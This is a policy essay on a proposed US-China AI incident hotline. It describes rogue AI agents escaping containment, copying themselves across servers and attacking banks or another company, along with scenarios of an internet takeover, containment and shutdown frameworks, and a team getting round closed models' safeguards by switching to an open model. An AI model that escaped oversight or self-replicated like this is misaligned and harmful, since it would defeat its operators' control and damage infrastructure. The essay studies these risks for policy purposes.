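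In the second scenario, China learns that a third country's leading AI company has trained a very advanced system, which has begun to behave strangely. It is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems connected to critical infrastructure. China might want to call Washington, and the two governments might have only minutes to work together.

Misattribution could also occur in Ruhl's scenario. If American power companies and banks found an intruder in their networks, Chinese hackers would be among the first suspects, and an early call from Beijing might keep Washington from blaming the wrong country. But the call would not stop the AI system. The two governments would have to act jointly within minutes, which requires a plan and technical means as well as a telephone. It is far from clear that either government has such a plan or the means to carry it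 out against a system that has escaped control.

Ruhl would pair the hotline with rules modeled on a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement required each country to tell the other at once about an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI version could also cover advance warnings, for instance before a country deploys a new AI-enabled military system. Advance warning has an advantage over a call in the middle of a crisis, because officers who already know that a new kind of drone is in the area are less likely to mistake its first malfunction for an attack. It would also reveal more than a crisis call, and neither government has offered it.

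### Talking before the crisis

The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit whose researchers wrote about the Washington summit on its last day, puts less weight on having a hotline than on using it regularly. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two capitals need "a habit of talking" before the first crisis comes.

People who have spoken every month know each other's voices and job titles, and have learned which technical terms don't translate. Routine calls also make an urgent one less alarming, because a call doesn't always mean that something terrible has happened.

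Steven Kelly of the institute had tried to start such a habit unofficially. In April 2026 he travelled to Shanghai and Beijing with two other American specialists to discuss AI systems that people can no longer control. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) reported in *Ahead of Beijing* that they had found a basis for structured talks, and argued that making common cause on such risks "is not a concession". Kelly presented a method, borrowed from intelligence work, for spotting the early signs of a loss of control. If both governments watched for the same signs, they would understand a warning the same way. The trip shows that Chinese researchers and some officials would discuss the subject with private visitors, but not that a duty officer in Beijing would discuss it with the US government in an emergency.

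The institute also worries about older hotlines. Its *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* calls direct lines one of the quiet successes of nuclear risk reduction but finds them ill-equipped for new technology. Its report *Securing the Signal* lists cyberattacks and deepfakes (convincing fake recordings made with AI) among the dangers, along with governments that refuse to respond or use a line for coercion. *Lost Signals* (Murphy, November 2026) examines whether leaders can still trust these lines when they need them most.

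Deepfakes matter because the case for a hotline depends on knowing who sent the message. People who speak often can more easily notice an impostor, though encryption and agreed codes would help more. The institute promotes its own crisis communication system, CATALINK, so it is not a neutral judge of the equipment.

The two militaries already have some regular contact. They held their annual talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), and discussed additional channels and faster ways to reach each other. Two days of talks a year is much less frequent contact than hourly tests. The two governments have had even less contact on AI. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted that they had gone more than two years without an official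 conversation on the subject after the Geneva talks of May 2024.

The American diplomat Richard Haass argued more broadly in June that meetings between US and Chinese officials should be so routine that they are no longer news, according to *US-China talks need to be ‘institutionalised’ to ease tensions in AI era* (Nurmamat, 2026). That is still a long way off, since journalists spent much of September working out whether one AI meeting had produced anything.

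*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, has the most detailed plan for making the channel routine. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Based on past experience, they think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit. Under their plan, the two governments would agree on definitions and notification procedures, and officials would meet after each incident to review it. These reviews would keep the channel in use between emergencies. They would also let each government check whether the other's first message had been true, which should make the next one easier to judge.

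### The Chinese ship

Two days before Bessent raised the hotline in New York, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Kahn cited the episode as an example of an accident that a hotline might keep from turning into a war. It is the best-documented real case relevant to the argument, but it supports the hotline less than it first seems to.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) places the episode in the spring, during the US war with Iran. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs the US military's special forces, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese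 ship* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was commercial or built for the government.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product. Commanders began planning an interception. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

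The story comes from four unnamed people, and the claim that the report "almost started a war" is the opinion of one of them. The military commands that reporters contacted did not respond. Some retellings also go beyond what CNN reported. Kahn wrote of an attempt to "seize" the ship and of parts bound for Iran. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's wording as "intercept" and "board". According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify where the ship was going.

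The table goes through the episode stage by stage. The last row describes an outcome that did not happen but that a hotline is supposed to contain.

| Stage | What US officials believed | What a call could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misidentifies the cargo | The analyst believed the answer | Nothing, as nobody knew of an error |
| The report circulates | A Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons | Washington could have asked Beijing about the cargo, at the risk of alerting a suspected smuggler |
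| Planes take off and a boarding party gets ready | The same | Beijing, if it had noticed the planes, could have asked what they were doing |
| Officials find the error | An AI tool had produced a false report | Washington could have explained the planes and disclosed a near miss |
| Troops board the ship (did not happen) | The same as before, until a search found no such parts | Washington could have explained the mistake and made clear that no wider attack was coming |

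In the first three rows, US officials did not know that they had an AI incident to report. They thought they had found a dangerous shipment, and a government that thinks so is more likely to keep quiet than to warn the shipper's government. Once they knew about the error, they could end the danger themselves by recalling the planes. A closer look at the report prevented the clash. This required no contact with China, and none of the accounts mentions any.

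In this case an American chatbot misled the Americans, and China may have seen nothing unusual. In the accidents that Sisson, Jiang and Ruhl describe, one country's machine misfires and the other country misreads the effects. The Soviet comparison doesn't fit either, because Johnson could explain the planes in 1967 only by knowing why they were flying, and in 2026 US commanders were themselves wrong about the reason.

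A call from Beijing might have helped more than one from Washington. If the ship's crew had reported military aircraft overhead, a Chinese officer could have called to ask why they were there, and the question might have prompted an American to recheck the intelligence report. But the Chinese officer would not have known that AI was involved, and so would have had no reason to use a channel for AI incidents. An ordinary military hotline would have worked better, if it didn't require two days' notice.

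The AI channel would have been most useful if the boarding had gone ahead. Beijing would have seen armed Americans on a Chinese ship in the middle of a war, with no way to tell whether further action would follow. A quick, honest explanation could have mattered a great deal, but it would have been awkward to give, because the Americans would have boarded the ship deliberately, for a mistaken reason. That is harder to accept than news of a stray drone, especially if people had died.

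Kahn is right that a hotline could help keep such an incident from growing, but only once someone in Washington had found the mistake. The episode is a better argument for checking AI-generated intelligence before anyone acts on it. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard for such checks across the US military and intelligence agencies.

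## The case that a warning is not enough when an AI system escapes control

Kahn thinks a hotline might keep an accident like the near-boarding of the Chinese ship from growing into a war. He is less sure it would help with a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Even when a call corrects a false belief about who ordered an attack, it cannot stop a program that is still running.

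In Kahn's example, a company or government in one country creates an AI that starts hacking banks around the world. The AI also copies itself onto servers in many places, so it would be hard to shut down without shutting down large parts of the internet. Kahn accepts that a warning might help the other country secure its financial systems before the damage grew too great, but he put the example under the heading "Phoning a friend ain't gonna help".

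Nobody has yet seen an incident like this. AI systems have already broken into other people's networks and out of the environments meant to contain them, as OpenAI's models did before the attack on Hugging Face. But *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) classes a full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps close. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*).

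Some researchers doubt that "rogue" is the right word. Vishal Misra, a computing professor whom Ortutay quotes, said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the test environments had extremely lax security. If he is right, better security at AI companies would prevent more harm than a hotline could. But a careless company can let a destructive program escape even if the program has no goals of its own, and the banks would need the same help.

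### The first week of an escape

The table follows Kahn's example, assuming that a Chinese company built the system and that Beijing warns Washington on the first day. The steps would be much the same if the countries' roles were reversed. The timings are guesses, meant only to show the order in which problems would arise.

| Time | What happens | What Washington could do | What it would need from others |
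|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | The company sees odd activity on its servers, and banks in several countries report break-ins. Nobody connects the two. | Treat the break-ins as ordinary crime or a foreign attack | The company would have to tell Beijing, and Beijing would have to call |
| Rest of day 1 | Beijing calls to say that an AI system is loose and attacking banks | Alert banks, slow large transfers, start looking for copies | Technical details from the company, so that engineers can recognize the system |
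| Days 2 and 3 | Copies turn up on servers in other countries | Ask American cloud companies to switch off affected machines and keep records | Other governments would have to do the same at about the same time |
| Days 4 to 7 | The remaining copies attack banks that had already cleaned their networks | Patch again, isolate data centers, run payments on backup systems | A joint decision on which networks to cut, and for how long |
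| Week 2 onwards | The attacks stop, but some copies may be dormant | Restore services gradually and keep watching | Agreement on when it is safe to reconnect |

With a fast program, most of this could happen in a day. In November 1988 a graduate student released a small self-copying program that infected about 6,000 computers within a day, a tenth of the internet then. Azhar (2026) recalls in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* that some institutions disconnected themselves for days. An AI agent might also adapt to attempts to stop it, which the 1988 program could not do.

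The period in the first row may also last much longer than a few hours. OpenAI's escaped models roamed the internet "unchecked for four days", according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), so assuming a call on the first day is optimistic.

Such a call would be most valuable while Washington still did not know what was attacking it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on this problem that RAND, a US research organization, ran four times in 2025. Participants played the president's most senior national security officials. They first heard that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody could tell them who was behind it. A week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the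 attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

In the first part of the game, the players had to weigh two responses that the United States could hardly pursue at once. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to mobilize to get ahead of any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had escaped, they wanted China's close cooperation immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

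This is a strong reply to Kahn, because an honest call from Beijing on the first day could have helped the players identify the right crisis. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, set up in advance so that officials on both sides would already know the danger. But they also wanted to use it to coordinate a response, which goes beyond a warning.

The exercise is evidence only of what experienced people think they would need, which might not work in practice. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts. All of them played Americans, so nobody faced a Chinese official's decision about whether to admit that a Chinese system had killed people in Los Angeles.

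### What a warned government could do

A government that heard about the bank attacks early could take four useful steps.

- It could protect payments. Officials could ask banks to delay large transfers, check unusual ones by hand and get backup systems ready. Long delays would do harm of their own, because companies couldn't pay wages and people might rush to withdraw money.
- It could patch software. If the warning identified the flaw that the system was using, engineers could close it before the attack reached them. A message that merely said an AI was attacking banks would give them nothing to fix.
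- It could ask cloud companies to switch off servers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies can turn off individual machines, but that a strong AI system runs across many of them, so there is "no single plug to pull".
- It could preserve evidence. Records and a captured copy of the program would help engineers learn how it spreads and where it came from. This can conflict with switching machines off, which may erase the most useful traces.

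The second and third steps depend heavily on technical detail. The company that built the system knows best how to recognize it, so attaching the company's technical notes to the warning could save days of work. A warning without those notes would still justify the first step.

Some of these measures make sense no matter who is attacking. The players in the RAND exercise called them "no-regret" responses, and their examples included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Such measures make a hotline more useful because Washington could act on a message from Beijing without fully believing it, since a false alarm would mean a day of extra checks for the banks.

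The warning itself has to get through. Players in one run pointed out that an AI this widespread would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making ordinary communication unreliable. A hotline that runs over the same networks might fail in the emergency Kahn describes. Elmgren and Koh list resilience, along with speed, expertise and protocols, among the gaps in existing US–China lines that a dedicated AI channel should fill.

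### What it could not do alone

Washington could order or persuade American companies to switch off their machines, but it has no such power over a server in Brazil or China. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI incident may begin in one country, but stopping a system entrenched worldwide will take either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". In Kahn's example, such a violation would mean American agencies breaking into foreign servers to delete the copies, which the servers' owners would see as an American cyberattack. A hotline could help Washington explain the intrusion to Beijing afterwards, but agreeing on it beforehand would be much better.

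Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment from neutralization. Containment means stopping the system from operating freely, for instance by cutting off the computers and networks it runs on. Neutralization means getting rid of the system, which has to happen before anyone lifts the containment measures, because otherwise the surviving copies can start again. In the bank example, one country that reconnected too early could undo a week of work by all the others. Two governments that shared only a warning would have no agreed way to decide when neutralization was complete.

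How hard the system is to stop depends on whether it is resisting. For an accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends something like the "circuit breakers" that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. They trigger automatically, and people can reset them quickly after separating the parts that were driving each other out of control. If the AI is working against the people trying to stop it, he recommends increasingly severe steps, each kept in place until someone verifies that it worked. On Misra's view, the 2026 incidents would be closer to the accidental kind, which also takes fewer resources to prepare for.

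He also sorts responses by severity. The mildest affect at most a single data center, and a company could carry them out alone. The next class, which would cover Kahn's example, includes shutting down groups of data centers and cutting network links. In the most severe class, governments would shut off power and other critical infrastructure. This might harm billions of people, so he reserves it for an AI that is about to take all control from humanity. His plan also calls for countries to agree in advance on how to shut systems down simultaneously, but the September texts include no such agreement.

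A desperate government might consider cutting off the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a global internet shutdown as one of several extreme measures that a country might, in principle, carry out alone and at short notice. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer found a complete shutdown particularly difficult. A partial one could disrupt the AI, though the AI would probably keep spreading. Either would do enormous harm. In 2024, a security company's faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies and government offices around the world, even though engineers knew how to reverse it.

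Governments have also done little to prepare at home. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that AI companies' safety policies set no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Because containment is most likely to work in the first hours, this supports having a response plan as well as early warning.

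The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, says no US federal plan covers what should happen when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. It sums up the problem as "reporting is not response". China's national emergency plan of February 2025 does list AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that need monitoring and prevention, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing is a sign of official concern, but it doesn't specify which servers Chinese officials should switch off or whom they should call in Washington.

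So Kahn is right about containment. The channel as announced would let one unprepared government tell another that something had gone badly wrong. That would help on the first day in the table, but much less on the days after it.

### The proposals at the UN Security Council

Several people have proposed doing more. On 23 September, two days before the White House announced the incident channel, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards on AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could endanger all of humanity if people manage it badly (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we could lose control of the future to AI".

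Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as the ban on AI-made biological weapons covered in Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026). Verification would follow, including ways to find out what a model can do, and the global alert system would come last. He also asked for common standards for testing models and for dealing with misuse and loss of control.

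The order makes sense because no government loses much by giving up AI-made plagues, so a ban is an easy way to begin, and a government that has checked another's models has better grounds for believing its warnings. Washington and Beijing have skipped to the last step. In Kahn's example, if American experts had already known what the escaped model could do, they could have started defending the banks without waiting for the Chinese company's notes. A global system would also have warned the other countries whose servers held copies, whereas the hotline connects only Washington and Beijing.

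The first of Amodei's steps, a ban on biological weapons, would not have helped the banks. The ban is valuable in itself, but it matters here mainly as practice in agreeing on something.

Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents, Roytburg reported. That would shorten the period in the first row of the table, when the company knows something is wrong and the banks do not. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its own AI development before and would do so again. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, went further and called for frontier AI to be licensed, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company would then need permission for its most advanced work, so officials would have a chance to stop a dangerous system before it could escape.

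The British government was receptive. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make AI central to the G20's discussions when Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and to seek a single set of global standards. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". As long as that remains US policy, the second and third of Amodei's steps are unlikely to go far, and the incident channel may be the most the administration will accept.

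Congress could provide an American alternative. IANS reported that Senator Cantwell's plan would combine safety requirements written by a US standards agency with a line to Beijing that explicitly covers loss of control over an autonomous system. The requirements would bind only companies under US law, so they would make an American system less likely to escape control but would not affect Chinese systems.

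### Technical exchange as a middle course

Researchers at two Washington think tanks had suggested something smaller before the September talks. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for the Carnegie Endowment on the eve of the Beijing summit in May, Singer (2026) wanted the two countries to begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, much as carmakers crash-test cars before selling them. Engineers could compare ways of organizing a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness.

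Singer would limit what the two sides share. He thought neither should explain the prompts it uses to try to extract sensitive data from a model, or hand over specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could itself be dangerous. He also rejected any deal in which the United States relaxed its chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises. He thought the talks had a better chance than those in Geneva in 2024 because China had begun to take extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had said its results resembled Anthropic's.

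MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, made a similar case for the Brookings Institution in July. They proposed that experts from government agencies meet often and tell each other how they find and reduce risks such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would also discuss how they keep models inside safe environments. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander thought even a crisis mechanism with agreed "red lines", which the analyst Paul Triolo had suggested, was too much to hope for in the next phase.

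They did allow that each side might promise to contact the other between meetings when something extraordinary or urgent happened. The incident channel, which the governments have since announced in outline, could easily become that promise, with the experts from the regular meetings available to interpret a call.

In the bank example, an exchange of this kind would help mostly before the escape. Better tests might reveal that a model could break out, and better containment might stop it. Some American engineers would also have met their Chinese counterparts and understood their terms. But the exchange would not commit anyone to switch off a server. None of these proposals sets out who would shut down which machines, on whose order, once copies were running in a dozen countries. Gruetzemacher's proposal for agreed shutdowns comes closest, but it is an academic framework, and the governments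 have not said that they are discussing one.

### Is a small channel worth starting with?

Supporters of the channel can accept nearly all of this and still want it. A warning gives a country time to act even without a joint plan, and Kahn himself gives the example of a country securing its banks. Other institutions could also use that time. The Financial Stability Board brings together financial authorities from the main economies, including the United States and China. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that the Board could extend its crisis coordination arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. This would need no new treaty. Central bankers who already know each other might protect payments faster than diplomats could, if someone warned them early enough.

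Small channels can also grow. Kelly and colleagues give this as one reason for getting into the habit of talking, and MacCarthy and Schonander think their exchange could in time become a wider network of specialist officials from many countries. Two days before the New York talks, Gewirtz and Sheehan argued in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that the two countries were not ready to slow down but still had plenty to talk about. If they are right, waiting for an agreement on joint shutdowns could leave the two countries without a hotline when the first serious incident comes.

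The record on growth is mixed, though. The Geneva talks of 2024 led to no second round, and when governments set up an international network of AI safety institutes that November, they left China out. Computer experts created an emergency response team after the self-copying program of 1988, which suggests that institutions often arrive only after a disaster makes them seem necessary. Such a delay was tolerable when the internet belonged mostly to universities and the military, but it would do far more damage now. The two governments should therefore use the channel's first quiet months to plan a joint response, starting with a limited task such as agreeing how to ask each other's cloud companies to switch off a machine.

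The wider schemes have a drawback that the small channel avoids. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the bigger danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. When OpenAI's models attacked his company, his team tried to defend it with closed American models, which only their makers can inspect or modify. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team turned to an open Chinese model. A defender in the second row of the table might well have the same problem.

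Roytburg also argues that the extensive testing, verification and coordinated pace of development that Amodei and Altman asked for are easiest for a few well-funded companies, including their own. That is a good reason to ask who would write the tests and what they would cost a smaller developer, but it doesn't make the two men's warnings false. Both also told the council that no single company or country should hold AI's power.

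Open models have their own weakness in Kahn's example, because anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it out of the developer's sight. There may then be no company that notices the escape or can supply the technical notes. Somani and colleagues warn that this makes such models harder to monitor. Delangue's objection therefore applies more to licensing and expensive testing than to emergency planning. A small company could afford to report an incident and follow an agreed procedure for shutting down its servers, and a government could ask for both without deciding whose models to allow.

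## The case for distrust: bargaining, secrecy and false alarms

Every plan so far, from a simple warning to a joint shutdown, depends on Washington and Beijing dealing honestly with each other. Some sceptics expect China to demand concessions in return for taking part. Others fear that a warning would give away secrets, or that an attacker would use the hotline to lie.

### What Beijing might want in return

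Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and wrote the article shortly before the Beijing summit in May.

McGuire's main evidence is the Geneva meeting of 2024. The United States sent technical experts to describe the most serious shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls, the US rules limiting which advanced AI chips Chinese buyers can get. Singer, who is more hopeful about talks, describes the meeting in much the same way. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind than about a terrorist with a dangerous model. If so, they have a reason to withhold cooperation on safety until they get chips.

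Mark Beall, who co-wrote *Ahead of Beijing*, heard similar complaints from Communist Party advisers, heads of AI labs and security strategists. He wrote in Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, that they raised export controls first, then limits on remote computing, then US trade blacklists. They asked only afterwards to move the conversation from competition to "managed risk". Beall concluded that Trump's pressure was working. But people who resented the controls and feared an accident might well raise these subjects in the same order, so his account doesn't show what they would trade.

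Elmgren and Koh, who want a channel, accept that China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier arrangements with the United States. They think the best protection against this is for both governments to fear accidents about equally, because neither would then delay a channel it needed itself.

Events since May give McGuire's prediction little support. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) reported that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed chip controls at the Beijing summit. It added that China had itself been restricting imports of American chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed the silence partly to China's progress towards making its own chips. In November Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip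 it may buy under license, AsiaOne reported. A government that discourages its companies from buying American chips is less likely to demand those chips in return for a hotline.

China also confirmed the incident channel in September without any published concession on chips, though it had not seemed eager. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) quoted a WIRED report that called China "noncommittal" about the hotline.

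The United States might also make concessions that nobody asked for. On 16 November Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Megaspeed is a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motives, and he was talking about the whole relationship with China, not about AI safety. But if he was right, Lutnick delayed the restrictions to keep relations calm, and a hotline that Washington valued would give officials another reason to do the same.

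In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel reports a related worry, that China benefits from long talks because they delay any change to the status quo. He thinks the solution is to discuss export controls in the economic talks rather than the safety talks. That will be hard because September's AI talks were part of the economic talks.

### Whether to tighten or loosen chip controls

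Experts disagree about what the United States should do with its chip controls if it wants China's help on safety. Domino Theory, a news site, set out the main positions after the May summit.

McGuire wants much tighter controls alongside a narrow dialogue. He estimated in May that China was eight months behind and would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He argued that closing the loopholes could extend the US lead to 18 or 24 months. Chinese leaders who saw no way to catch up would then, in his view, want an agreement that also restrained American AI. He thinks they would keep to it for fear that the US would use its superior models to detect cheating.

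Anthropic also supports tighter controls, but for a different reason. The company argued that if Chinese models catch up, firms in both countries will rush out products with less testing, and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Its argument also omits the competition among American labs, which would continue even if every Chinese lab closed.

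Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that such a strategy would make technical talks on safety "harder, not easier". Chinese engineers have little reason to help people who tell them that their country's progress depends on theft. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further, calling the controls "an act of aggression". He would consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact, partly because they did not stop China from building powerful AI. Singer wants the talks but rejects that trade.

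The dispute depends largely on why China would cooperate. Tighter controls should help if it would do so only from weakness, but if it fears an accident for its own sake, they are unnecessary for that purpose and may do harm. The answer also depends on what kind of cooperation Washington wants. In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 24 September, McGuire argued that countries have agreed to limit a vital weapon only when they were roughly equal or when one of them had decided that it could not win. The Soviet Union accepted a lopsided treaty on medium-range missiles in 1987 because its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had concluded that it could no longer afford the race.

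That history is a good reason to doubt that China will soon accept limits on its models, but a much weaker reason to doubt a hotline, which limits nobody's models. MacCarthy and Schonander objected in July that McGuire was treating talks on reducing risk as negotiations for an arms control deal. McGuire thinks the two countries should share their views of AI risks, but he objects to offering chips in exchange for the talks.

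### The November restrictions

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. According to Tang, data centers abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify who is really using their machines. Exporters need new licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. The department gave companies with pending or ongoing sales 90 days to get a license (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*) and skipped the usual public comment period.

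China objected the next day. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two sides (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the United States had departed from the two presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

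Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said afterwards that competition over the technology would not affect their understanding on military AI.

This counts against the strongest version of Triolo's warning, because tighter controls did not end high-level contact on AI. They also make it harder to argue that the talks had already bought China relief on chips. But the meeting is a weak test of anything else. Xi was hosting a summit of Pacific leaders, and snubbing Trump at three days' notice would have done him serious harm. Triolo was also writing about technical talks, which China could slow down without cancelling anything in public. For example, an official could put off a meeting on message formats until the spring without it making the news.

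Shenzhen does not show that pressure works, either. McGuire predicts that China will offer more on safety once it loses hope of catching up, and one rule could hardly have had that effect in three days. The presidents might have reached the same understanding without it. Better evidence would be whether the two governments finish building the incident channel while the rule is in force, and whether China carries out its threat. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, analysts counted the new curbs among several strains on the relationship.

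### What a warning gives away

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that in July former US officials recommended AI talks because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's "advances, risks and vulnerabilities". Chinese officials can read that argument too, and each government has a reason to say as little as possible if the talks are valuable to the other's intelligence services.

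American politicians worry more about what China would learn. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor in May that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, also a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, were open to the talks, so the disagreement does not follow party lines. Companies are cautious too. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor.

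A short warning would reveal less than talks would, but it could still reveal a lot. Suppose a secret American military AI agent escapes by using an unknown flaw in the software that runs office routers, and starts spreading through Chinese networks. If Washington reports this, it reveals that the agent exists and can find such flaws by itself. If it names the flaw, Chinese engineers can protect their networks, but Chinese hackers can also use it against any American office that hasn't installed a fix. If it gives the time of the escape, Beijing learns how long the Americans took to notice.

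Officials could easily decide to wait, hoping to stop the agent before anyone in China finds it. Each hour they waited would make the call harder, because they would also have to explain the delay.

Elmgren and Koh would keep the channel voluntary and give both governments a standard form to fill in, based on existing systems for recording AI incidents. A form helps because officials can settle in advance, with their lawyers and intelligence agencies, what they are willing to put in each box. It also makes a missing answer easier to notice. But because reporting would be voluntary, either government could stay silent, and it is most likely to do so when the AI system involved is secret and the accident looks most like an attack.

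Before the New York talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television asked in a post whether the United States should first investigate its own companies and open them to outside audits, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The question suggested that Beijing wanted disclosure to start with the United States. The broadcaster also called for distinguishing a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The center, a left-leaning US think tank, welcomed this as a basis for discussion. A sceptic might see it as a way to bring up chip controls again by classing them as competition.

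Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy center at Georgetown University, thinks Americans could influence China just by being open about what they are seeing. The think tank took up the idea and suggested a technical briefing for Chinese officials on the Hugging Face attack. The United States would give up little by doing this, since OpenAI had already disclosed the incident. The briefing would also be useful practice, though it wouldn't show whether either government would report an accident the public didn't know about.

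### When an attacker claims an accident

In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping its own companies. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, and says neither government trusts the other to judge intent. A hotline for AI accidents has the same weakness, because the caller is asking the other side to believe that nobody ordered the damage, which may look the same either way.

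An attacker would have good reason to claim falsely that its cyberattack was a runaway program. If Beijing believed this about an American attack, it might delay its response for a few hours while the attack took effect. Washington could be deceived in the same way. This possibility makes honest calls less credible, and a simple calculation shows by how much, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of how real governments behave.

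In a hypothetical 100 incidents, a foreign AI system damages a country's networks, and that country's government initially expects 30 to be attacks and 70 to be accidents. If honest governments call to report 90% of accidents, it receives 63 honest calls. If attackers call to claim an accident 60% of the time, it also receives 18 false ones. The 81 calls sound alike, so a call lowers the government's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 30% to about 22%.

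Now suppose the caller adds details that the receiver can check. An honest government would supply them in 90% of accidents, and an attacker would supply them 10% of the time. Of the calls with these details, 63 are honest and 3 are false, so the chance of an attack falls to 3 in 66, or about 5%.

| What the receiver gets | From attackers | From honest governments | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
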